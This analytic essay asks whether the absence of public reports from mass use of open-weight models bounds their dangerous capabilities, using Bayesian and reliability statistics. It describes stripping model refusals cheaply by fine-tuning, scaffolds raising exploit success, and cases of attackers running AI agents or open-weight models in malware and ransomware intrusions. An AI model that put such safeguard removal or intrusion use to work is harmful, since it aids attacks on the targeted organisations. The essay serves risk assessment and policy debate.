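# Does mass public use of open-weight models bound their undiscovered dangerous capabilities?

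## The argument from public use and the claim it must support

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can log, filter or refuse any request. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the largest open-weight models at about a trillion parameters and noted that they had been coming from Chinese laboratories.

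The argument from public use starts from this openness. A very large number of people use a popular open-weight model, for every purpose they can think of. If it could do something seriously dangerous, the argument goes, somebody would have noticed by now.

The argument matters because publication is permanent. Nobody can delete the copies of the weights that strangers have made. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in *Public Safety* (2024) that a release cannot feasibly be reversed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point for advanced models. Defenders of open release accept it too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

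Users can modify the model because its tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same numbers, called weights, as its knowledge. A developer usually teaches the model to refuse during post-training, the training that follows the first large run and shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can undo this with further training, called fine-tuning, which usually needs only a small amount of data. NTIA cites work that removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without degrading its performance. Filters that run outside the model are even easier to remove, because a user can run the model without them.

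Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which reported the case to NTIA, concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final". A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can also raise its performance without changing the weights. Users therefore build many different systems from the model a developer publishes. NTIA observes that outsiders rarely learn of these systems unless the user uploads them.

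### No report and no harm

People make two different arguments from public use. The no-report argument is that nobody has reported the capability, so the model lacks it. The no-harm argument is that no serious harm has followed the release, so the release was safe. People switch between the two without saying so, although the evidence and conclusions differ.

The main premise of the no-report argument comes from the July 2026 letter. Its signatories hold that open weights let a broad community of researchers and developers examine a model's behaviour and identify its vulnerabilities, much as open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Microsoft and Meta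 were among the first to sign and Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, did not sign. The signatories do not claim that a lack of reported hazards shows that none exist. But they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means treating a hazard that nobody has demonstrated as if it did not exist.

NTIA came closer to the bare inference in 2024, when it wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from open sources on the internet. In the same chapter, it acknowledged that earlier evaluations may not have covered all the available open models. NTIA relied more on expert studies than on the record of public use, but it made the same inference from "nobody has found it" to "it is not there".

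Lambert is the clearest proponent of the no-harm argument. In April 2026 he recalled the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 and observed that both waves "came and went". On 6 October he applied the same reasoning to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found "little public evidence that much has changed" over a month after its release. By 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he still largely stood by this but was nervous about it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarized the 6 October post for Spanish-speaking readers as finding that nobody had publicly attributed serious attacks to the model, which weakened the case for a ban.

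The blogger Scott Alexander makes a forward-looking version of the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He expects trouble from open weights but would wait for a first "foreshock" before restricting them. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react to the first small attack. He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between those two points. In that case, the absence of attacks would give governments no evidence about what the next attempt could do.

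The critics dispute different steps of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, replied to the July letter in *AI #179 Part 2* that its safety claims hold for true open-source software, which many people read, but mostly do not carry over to weights. He also reports a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who rejected the letter's assumption that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, worries about hidden use. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (2026), he lists among the dangers the ability to find zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) "in the shadows". An attacker who does this has good reason to keep quiet. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano,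 Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model directly instead of waiting for victims to appear.

Lambert's October position shows why the two arguments should be kept separate. He accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the capability threshold that had caused the alarm, and says that little visible harm followed. If he is right about both, the public can have a dangerous capability for weeks without much visible harm, so a lack of visible harm is poor evidence that a capability is absent. His case for calm has to rest on something else, such as the work of defenders or the difficulty of turning a software flaw into a successful attack.

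### What public use measures

The confusion involves three quantities. The ordinary rate is the share of everyday queries that draw hazardous output from the model. The ceiling is the most the model can do on a dangerous task with any method someone could actually use, including prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning and many repeated attempts. Harm is the damage people do with the model's help.

Public use, meaning the unplanned use of a released model by people for their own purposes, samples the ordinary rate. Most of these people want a letter drafted or a program fixed. Even an enormous number of their queries can fall far short of the conditions that would reveal the ceiling.

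Suppose a hypothetical model has ten million users who each send a hundred queries in the first month. It produces a working software exploit in one of every ten attempts inside a purpose-built scaffold, but never in ordinary chat. If nobody builds the scaffold, a billion queries produce no exploit, so the measured rate is zero even though the model's maximum success rate is 10%. If five people build it and make one attempt each, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. No exploit is still the more likely result, and the other 999,999,995 queries don't change that probability.

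In practice, everyday use of a model differs from use inside a purpose-built scaffold. Lawfare reported in 2026 that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, had searched for zero-days by running older commercial and open-weight models inside his own software harness. People were already using such models for ordinary work, but Provos changed the method. He called his account "Finding Zero-Days With Any Model".

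The harm a model causes can be smaller or larger than its capability ceiling suggests. A model may be able to help with a weapon that nobody builds. NTIA points out that design information may not be the highest barrier to a biological or chemical weapon, because making the agent still takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It also notes that hackers may not want to spend time on new tools when the old ones work. Alexander adds that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero. But a model with a modest ceiling can still do a lot of damage if it is used at scale. NTIA thought in 2024 that the most significant near-term cyber risk might be phishing and other forms of deception, which require little capability.

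Release decisions usually depend on the capability ceiling, because a developer can measure it at least roughly before publishing, whereas harm becomes visible only after release, when the weights cannot be recalled. The most capable users will also work towards the ceiling. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe discussed how states will post-train open-weight models into cyber weapons. No amount of ordinary chat would show what a model could do after such post-training.

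A fair objection is that people ultimately care about harm. NTIA's own framework uses marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models, search engines and existing tools already allow. A model can have a high ceiling but a low marginal risk if attackers already had equivalent help. Lambert makes a related point about cost. In April he guessed that serving a model on the scale of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had started the argument, would take on the order of a hundred high-end processors and $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can pay that than can download a file. Both objections are sound, but neither makes the ordinary rate a better guide. They show that "the most the model can do" means little without specifying who is using it and with what resources.

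### A claim that could turn out false

In his first October post, Lambert said his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cause AI harms of a kind not seen before. He had said that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked, and he later admitted that he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. The prediction was also too vague. The two sides had not agreed on what separated a bad month for security teams from a disaster, so each could cite the same events as evidence that it was right.

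A testable claim about a model's capability needs five entries. The cyber example below takes its task from a benchmark that Anthropic used, as summarised in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The other entries are illustrative.

| Entry | What it settles | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model must do, in terms that an outsider can check | Build a complete exploit for a publicly known bug in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, on an isolated test machine |
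| Success threshold | How often it must succeed, and with how much human help | At least 1 full success per 100 attempts, with no human help on the exploit itself |
| Modification budget | What users may spend on fine-tuning, scaffolds and computing | $10,000 in total, including the removal of safeguards |
| Users | Whose skill counts | A team of up to three people who write exploits for a living |
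| Period | When the claim begins and lapses | The six months after publication of the weights |

The claim is that, in the six months after release, no team of up to three professional exploit writers with $10,000 to spend could get the model to build, without help, a complete exploit for a known V8 bug in at least 1% of attempts.

Every entry can change the verdict. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on this benchmark, or about 12%, so it has the capability if the threshold is one in a hundred but not if it is one in two. The choice of task also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks but only one from November 2025 on another part of its testing. The budget matters too, because removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, according to Vonk. A claim that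 allowed users only $500 would therefore describe a model that refuses more requests than the one attackers will run.

Fixing the entries in advance also keeps both sides from changing the claim to suit the evidence. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can dismiss any demonstration because it took fine-tuning, an expert, or too many tries, and a critic can dismiss any run of failures by imagining a richer attacker. The period must be fixed too, because scaffolds improve and people learn how to work with a model, so a claim that was true in the first month after release may be false in the tenth even though the weights have not changed.

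Even with all five entries in place, the claim remains difficult to support because it concerns what a team could do, and the public record contains only what people did and chose to publish.

### What silence is worth

Software testing has the same difficulty. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called program testing very effective for showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A passing test shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried. In the same lecture, he mocked people who took comfort from the sales figures of badly designed computers, saying they might as well argue that smoking must be healthy because so many people do it.

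Hillel Wayne, a writer on software methods, describes several exceptions to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a small set of inputs, a tester can try them all. If someone proves that a whole class of inputs must behave alike, testing one of them is enough. Neither exception helps much with a language model. There are far too many possible prompts to try, even without counting scaffolds and fine-tuned versions, and nobody has proved that a model that fails at a task under one wording will fail under the others.

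Dijkstra was writing about certainty, but most decisions about AI models depend on probabilities, so a lack of reported dangerous capabilities can still be useful evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to examine the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. If finding a fossil midway in form between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence against a shared ancestor. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the find would have been if the ancestor had existed. Because the fossil record is patchy, the failure is only weak evidence. In the extreme case, a search provides no evidence at all, as when a fishing net with a wide mesh comes up without small fish whether or not the lake holds any.

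The same rule applies to models. A lack of reports is evidence that a model lacks a capability only to the extent that we would expect the public to have found and reported it. To make this exact, let p be the probability, before looking at the public record, that the model has the capability. Let q be the probability that the public would have found and reported it by now if the model has it. Assume that no false report survives checking.

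Picture 1,000 models for which p is 20%. Of these, 200 have the capability and 800 do not. If q is 30%, the public exposes 60 of the 200 and misses 140. The silent models are then those 140 plus the 800 harmless ones, 940 in all, and 140 out of 940 is about 15%. If q is 95%, the public misses only 10, and 10 out of 810 is about 1.2%. In general, the probability that a model has the capability, given silence, is

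p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

The formula returns p when q is zero, as with the wide-meshed net, and zero when q is one. Put in terms of odds, silence multiplies the odds that the capability is there by 1 − q, so a low q lowers the probability only slightly. Halving a 20% suspicion to 10% takes a q of about 56%, and bringing it down to 1% takes about 96%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins at 50% ends at about 41% when q is 30%, and at nearly 5% when q is 95%.

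The number of users affects the formula only through q, which depends on the specific claim and task. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot write a persuasive phishing email. Any curious user can check that in an evening and has little reason to hide the answer, so q would be close to one after a few weeks of public use. For the V8 claim in the table, q is the chance that a skilled team spent real money on that task with that model, succeeded, and then told the public. A few weeks without reports from millions of users could therefore nearly settle the phishing claim while providing little evidence about the exploit claim.

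## Counting who seriously tried, and whether we would have heard

The chance q that the public would have exposed a capability by now depends on whether anyone has made a competent attempt and on the reporting probability, which is the chance that the public learns of an attempt that succeeds. A competent attempt is a serious try at the hazardous task by someone with the skill, tools and computing budget to bring the capability out. The published figures on open-weight models count downloads, tokens and research papers, and don't measure either factor. Anyone using them as evidence therefore has to estimate how many competent attempts they include.

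### The operational profile

Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to predict from tests how often a program would fail in service. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, explained how to build an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input users will give a system and each one's share of the total. Testers then draw test cases in the same proportions. If a deadline cuts testing short, the functions customers use most will have been tested most, and the failure rate in the tests is a fair estimate of the rate customers will see.

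The method can miss rare operations whose failure would be serious. Suppose one in a million operations at a telephone exchange is a restart after a power failure. An engineer who runs 100,000 tests drawn from the profile has about a 90% chance of never testing a restart. The engineer's estimate of everyday reliability is still sound, because customers rarely encounter a restart either. But everyday reliability is the wrong thing to estimate if a failed restart would cut off a city's emergency calls.

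Public use tests a model on the inputs people ordinarily send, so it is a good measure of how often dangerous capabilities appear in ordinary use but a poor measure of the most dangerous things the model can do. Attackers choose their own inputs, and a team that wants an exploit will spend weeks sending the model almost nothing but prompts aimed at getting one.

### How much use, and for what

Most counts of open-weight use come from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish models for others to download. Nathan Lambert, whose case for calm appeared above, helps run one of the main counts. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and put their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of these.

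In August, Fortune (2026) reported a much larger number for Alibaba alone, more than 3 billion downloads in six months. It reported 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta since the start of the year. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would give a little over 900 million in six months. Growth may explain part of the gap, but the two counts probably don't cover the same files. For example, Lambert and Brand leave out models that don't generate text.

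Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download, including requests from scripts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download a small old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce such noise, they counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Old models still had a suspiciously large share, so some analyses included only downloads of models less than a year old. Hugging Face also attributes tens of millions of requests to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

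Other errors make the count too low. A company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and offer it to a million customers. Cloud providers store copies, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends hold despite these errors because other measures of use move the same way. They are probably right about which model families are popular, but downloads still don't measure how many people used a model, let alone how many tried something dangerous with it.

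The totals also combine downloads of very different models. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face pages that state a size, and models above 100 billion for about 1%. Many of the smallest only sort text or label images. Even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, about three quarters of downloads are of models with under 10 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models, which have caused most of the alarm, have around a trillion. Lambert and Brand found that GLM-4.7, an earlier member of the family that includes GLM-5.3, had far fewer downloads than was typical for a model of its size. Anyone arguing from public use should therefore cite the download figure for the model in question, because billions of downloads of small models are almost no evidence about a large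 one.

Counts of tokens (words or parts of words) come closer to measuring activity. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens handled by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. Roleplay, which includes games, interactive fiction and adult content, made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, followed by programming at roughly 15–20%. For Chinese open-weight models, roleplay made up about 33%, while programming and technology together made up 39%.

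Those shares describe mid-2025, and traffic has grown substantially since then. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives 210 trillion tokens for the week that ended on 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as in the same week a year earlier. OpenRouter now handles twice as many tokens in a week as Aubakirova and colleagues had in their whole dataset. Open-weight models carried about a third of the traffic in late 2025. By June 2026, the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model. The mix of tasks has probably shifted too, because programming grew from about 11% of tokens across all models to more than half during 2025.

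The programming share is not an upper limit on attempts to write exploits, because of how OpenRouter produced the categories. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the text of any prompt. OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount, and used at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Programming requests often run to more than 20,000 tokens, so the classifier may process little more than 1% of one. It puts repairing a website and building an exploit in the same category, and it may file an exploit request written as fiction under roleplay. Users who want to hide what they are doing can also decline the discount, which keeps their prompts out of the sample.

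They can also avoid OpenRouter altogether. Its figures leave out models that people run on their own machines, as well as the developers' own services and consumer apps. Longpre and colleagues judged its user base and choice of models too limited to represent open-weight use overall. Aubakirova and colleagues defend it as a broad sample but concede that no central service can record a good part of the use of small models.

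Internet scans show some of this private use. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which software accepts requests) open to the internet. Only 2% required authentication. Such scans miss anyone who configured their machine properly or kept it offline, as a skilled team working on something illegal probably would.

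### Why a success might stay unknown

A company that serves a closed model can search its logs after an attack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. Nobody holds such logs for a model on a private computer. A commercial host that runs open-weight models could keep and search logs, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that much open-weight use goes through hosts. But an attacker who worries about logs can run the model on their own computer instead.

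Attackers can also use other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Any records on such a machine would lead investigators to its owner first.

Whether we would hear of a dangerous capability depends at least as much on users' motives as on logs. A criminal who finds a working exploit loses it once the software's maker learns of it and issues a fix. An intelligence service has the same reason to keep quiet, and more discipline. Because these users would hide a success, a month without reports is about equally likely whether they are succeeding or failing.

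Other people would report a success but can't recognise one. Software exploits can be tested quickly by running them on a test machine, but testing biological instructions takes longer. A layperson who asks for help with a dangerous pathogen may get pages of confident instructions but, without a laboratory and the training to use it, can't tell whether they would work. If that person posts the answer online, readers can't easily tell either. Untrained users therefore raise false alarms about useless answers and fail to report useful ones.

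Experts can judge the answer, but they may not publish what they find. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it, often 90 days, which is about half of the six-month period in the V8 claim above. A biologist may decide that even a careful description would help someone do harm. Experts can also announce that a model can do something without explaining how. That would be enough for the argument from public use, which only requires us to hear that someone succeeded. But such announcements are harder for outsiders to check, and a cautious expert may tell only the developer or a government.

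### What incident reports can see

Public incident databases might reveal capabilities that users don't report. They collect cases in which AI contributed to harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, probably the best known, draws largely on news coverage. An event gets an entry only if a journalist or contributor connects it to an AI system. Someone who uses a model to build an exploit on an isolated machine and then deletes it has shown that the model has the capability, but there is no incident to record.

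In threat-intelligence reports, security companies and government teams describe the attackers they are tracking. These reports reveal more because they draw on malware, captured servers and victims' computers. A victim's computer shows what an attacker did, but seldom which tools the attacker used to prepare. Phishing emails and exploits aren't labeled with the model that wrote them, so investigators usually learn about the model only if the attackers leave a trace of it.

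One documented case is LameHug, malware that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, described in July 2025 after government bodies received it by email. The malware contained plain-language instructions, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba hosted on Hugging Face's servers. The model turned them into computer commands, which the malware ran to collect information and documents from the infected machine. CERT-UA linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

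Investigators could identify the model because the attackers sent the malware to people who might report it and had it call Qwen by name on a public service, so anyone who took the program apart could read the name. If they had run Qwen on their own computers and written the commands in advance, investigators would have found ordinary malware. The case proves that attackers used an open-weight model, but it doesn't expose a dangerous capability. It is also little evidence of the most Qwen can do, since the commands were routine ones that any competent administrator could write.

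More recent campaigns have used AI much more heavily, and at least one was exposed partly by chance. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations, using AI agents to break into systems and steal data while a human approved the agents' steps. As the headline indicates, investigators could reconstruct the method because the attackers had left their infrastructure exposed. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) reconstructs an operation in which one person ran 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

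Such reports show that people attempt serious attacks with AI, and that some of these attempts become public. We can't use them to estimate how likely an attempt is to become public, because we would also need to count the attempts that never did. The known cases also disproportionately involve careless operators and campaigns with many victims. A team that used a model once, against one target, and cleaned up afterwards would be much harder to find.

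### The people who do publish

Still, the reporting probability is well above zero, because many people want to publish and compete to do so. A researcher who shows that a popular model can do something alarming gets citations, talks and job offers, and a hobbyist gets an audience. Rival developers also have a commercial reason to look, and Anthropic, for example, has tested GLM-5.3. Niels Provos published his method for finding zero-days rather than keeping it secret.

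Open weights also permit research that a closed model prevents. A researcher can fine-tune the model without asking anyone, examine its internal activity, and run the same version again years later. The maker of a closed model can close a tester's account or withdraw the version under test. The researchers who removed Llama 2's refusals needed the weights, as did anyone who wanted to check their result.

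Academics often use open-weight models. Among the 2026 research papers that *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers, 44.0% of those that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Of the papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. So if ordinary research methods can reveal a capability, many researchers have a chance to notice it and write about it, and defenders of open release are right to count this in their favour.

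It helps them less with the hardest tasks. A paper that uses Qwen to sort survey answers adds to the 44.0% but doesn't test any dangerous capability, and the study warns that a model included in a comparison of many isn't necessarily the main object of research. Academics also need ethical approval, and their experiments must be lawful. They can attack a copy of a browser on their own machine, but they can't attack a hospital or make a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work. Their eagerness to publish most increases the chance of a report when the task is legal, cheap and easy to score.

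### A hypothetical year of use

To see how these pieces combine, imagine one popular open-weight model over one year. Every input below is an assumption, chosen for round numbers.

- People hold 10 billion conversations with the model.
- One conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt at a particular hazardous task.
- One serious attempt in 100 is competent.
- The reporting probability is 10%.

The first two assumptions give 100,000 serious attempts, and the third leaves 1,000 competent ones. If all 1,000 succeeded, the public would hear of about 100.

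Nobody has reported a success, which is about as much evidence as 100 failures by people who would certainly have told us had they succeeded. Suppose the model succeeds in 1% of competent attempts, the attempts are independent, and each success has a 10% chance of becoming public. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of producing a public success, so the chance of hearing of none from 1,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For 100 attempts with certain reporting, it is 0.99 to the power of 100, which is also about 37%. The two results stay close as long as the success rate is low. Any formal bound on that rate therefore has to use 100 as the number of attempts, rather than 1,000 or 10 billion.

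In the previous section's terms, q is then about 63% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred competent attempts. A 20% probability that the model has such a capability would fall to about 8%. That is real evidence, but much weaker than one might expect from 10 billion conversations.

Fairly ordinary assumptions can produce a reporting probability as low as 10%. If 80% of successful users recognise what they have, 25% of those tell anybody outside their own circle, and half of these accounts reach the public in a form that others believe, the product is 10%.

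The total number of conversations is the easiest input to defend. Aubakirova and colleagues put the average request on OpenRouter at about 5,400 tokens in late 2025. According to Yicai Global's figures, the busiest model there handled 65 trillion tokens in one week of November 2026, which would be about 12 billion requests of that size. Agents send many requests for a single task. If a conversation takes 60 requests, a year at that pace would be about 10 billion conversations.

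The four inputs are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. They differ in how wrong each could be. The table varies one input at a time, over a range that is also an assumption, and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Equivalent fully reported attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the year | 10 billion | 3 billion to 30 billion | 30 to 300 |
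| Share that are serious attempts | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Share of serious attempts that are competent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 | 1 to 5,000 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 1% to 50% | 10 to 500 |

The share of serious attempts that are competent affects the answer most, because it varies widely between tasks. Perhaps half of the serious attempts at a persuasive phishing email are competent. If only one in 10,000 serious attempts at the V8 exploit is competent, there were 10 competent attempts in the year, and the public record provides only as much evidence as one. Finding out who has the skill and money for the task would therefore improve the estimate more than studying download figures. An organised bounty would help more than another billion users, because it attracts skilled people and pays them to report.

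The average reporting probability can also mislead, because the people most likely to try a task may be the least likely to talk about it. Suppose researchers make 100 of the year's 1,000 competent attempts and publish 91% of their successes, while criminals and intelligence services make the other 900 and 1% of their successes become public. The average is still 10%, but researchers now supply 91 of the 100 equivalent attempts and the others supply 9. If researchers may not lawfully try the task, only the other 900 attempts remain, and the lack of public reports about them is only as much evidence as 9 attempts whose successes would certainly have been reported.

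## What can be concluded when nothing has been found

The lack of any reported success in the hypothetical year of use is about as informative as 100 fully reported attempts that all failed. A rule from medical statistics converts such a run of failures into an upper limit on the success rate. The limit holds only if the attempts are independent and later attempts resemble earlier ones, and public use of a model fits neither condition well.

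### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a particular complication can't conclude that the risk is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons in this position to take 3/n as the maximum risk, where n is the number of operations, which gives 1% for 300 operations. The paper credits the formula to Hanley, who published it with Lippman-Hand in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

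The derivation is short. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same chance r of producing the event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − r)^n. The limit is the value of r at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to n above 30 because the approximation is poor for small samples. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

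The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand, just as the probability that a model has a capability depended on p as well as q.

For the hypothetical year, the limit depends on what counts as a trial. If every conversation counts, n is 10 billion and the limit is 3 in 10 billion per conversation. If only the 100 effective attempts count, the limit is 3% per competent attempt. The second figure is 100 million times the first, but both follow from the same absence of reported successes. The 1,000 competent attempts made up one in 10 million conversations, so dividing 3 in 10 billion by one in 10 million gives a limit of 0.3% on publicly known successes per competent attempt. Only one success in ten would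 have become public, so the limit on all successes is ten times higher, or 3%.

The smaller figure is the highest plausible chance that a randomly chosen conversation leads to a publicly reported success. It might interest a company that plans to use the model on a customer help page. But judging the capability ceiling means considering a team that attempts the exploit in every conversation, so the 3% is the relevant limit.

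A 3% success rate is not very reassuring, because a team that can try 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success (0.97^100 is about 5%). The threshold for the V8 claim in the first section was one success per 100 attempts, and ruling that out would take about 300 fully reported failures, or 3,000 competent attempts with a 10% reporting probability. High success rates are much easier to exclude. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of attempts on the V8 benchmark, and 25 fully reported failures would be enough to reject that rate.

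With very few attempts, the absence of public reports may not rule out even a 100% success rate. The previous section considered a year in which only 10 people made a competent attempt at the exploit. Even if all 10 had succeeded, the chance that none of the successes became public would be 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.

Some statisticians object to the rule because it is deliberately pessimistic. If every success rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the average rate after 100 failures is 1/102, or about 1%, a third of the upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations or decisions, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining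 several such limits compounds the pessimism. Both points apply here. The 3% is roughly the highest success rate that remains plausible after 100 failures, but it would be a poor estimate of how often attackers will succeed. A better estimate would start from other evidence, such as whether the model can do slightly easier versions of the task.

### Attempts that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. Users of a popular model copy prompts from the same forums and download the same scaffolds, so many of their attempts repeat what others have already tried.

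Suppose that the year's 1,000 competent attempts used only 20 distinct methods, with 50 people trying each. Suppose also that a method works either for everyone competent who tries it or for nobody. If a method worked, all 50 of its users would succeed, and the chance that none of these successes became public would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. We can therefore take silence about a method as good evidence that it fails. But we have learned this about 20 methods, so n is 20. Writing w for the share of methods that work:

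(1 − w)^20 = 0.05, so w = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At most about 14% of methods like those work. (The shortcut 3/n would give 15%, because it is less accurate when n is small.) An attacker needs only one working method. If people devise another 100 of the same sort, the limit allows for about 14 that work.

The 14% would apply to a wider pool of methods only if the 20 were a random sample from it, and users don't choose at random. They try what is cheap, popular and already documented. We can't conclude anything about methods that nobody has tried, such as fine-tuning on a dataset that doesn't exist yet.

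The absence of public reports rules out less if a working method succeeds only occasionally. If it works for one competent user in ten, each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a public success, and 50 attempts have about a 39% chance of exposing the method. The upper limit on the share of methods that work then rises from 14% to about 35%. If each method works for only one user in a hundred, all 20 could work and there would still be a 37% chance that none became public.

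More variety would lower the limit. If the same 1,000 people had used 500 methods, two people to each, and working methods were again reliable, the limit would fall to about 3% of methods. This is an advantage of public use over a small team of testers, because people with odd purposes and odd equipment will try things that a professional wouldn't. The size of this advantage depends on how many distinct methods the competent users try, which download and token counts don't measure.

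Attempts can also fail together even when nobody has copied anyone else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss safety systems that run several versions of a program, each written by a different team, so that the errors of a faulty version can be masked. In the experiments they cite, the extra versions improved reliability, but by much less than they would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Exploit teams may similarly all get stuck at the same step. Their failures would then show that this step is hard, but we would learn little from them about what happens once someone gets past it and publishes a tool that gets everyone else past it too.

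### How long a quiet record lasts

Littlewood and Strigini were mainly concerned with software whose failure can kill people, such as software for aircraft and nuclear plants. They asked what we can infer from a period of perfect operation about the period that follows.

Suppose that a program fails at some constant but unknown rate λ, so that its chance of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). Before the test, treat every value of λ as equally likely. A failure-free test of length t₀ makes high rates less believable, and the updated weight on each value is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

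∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

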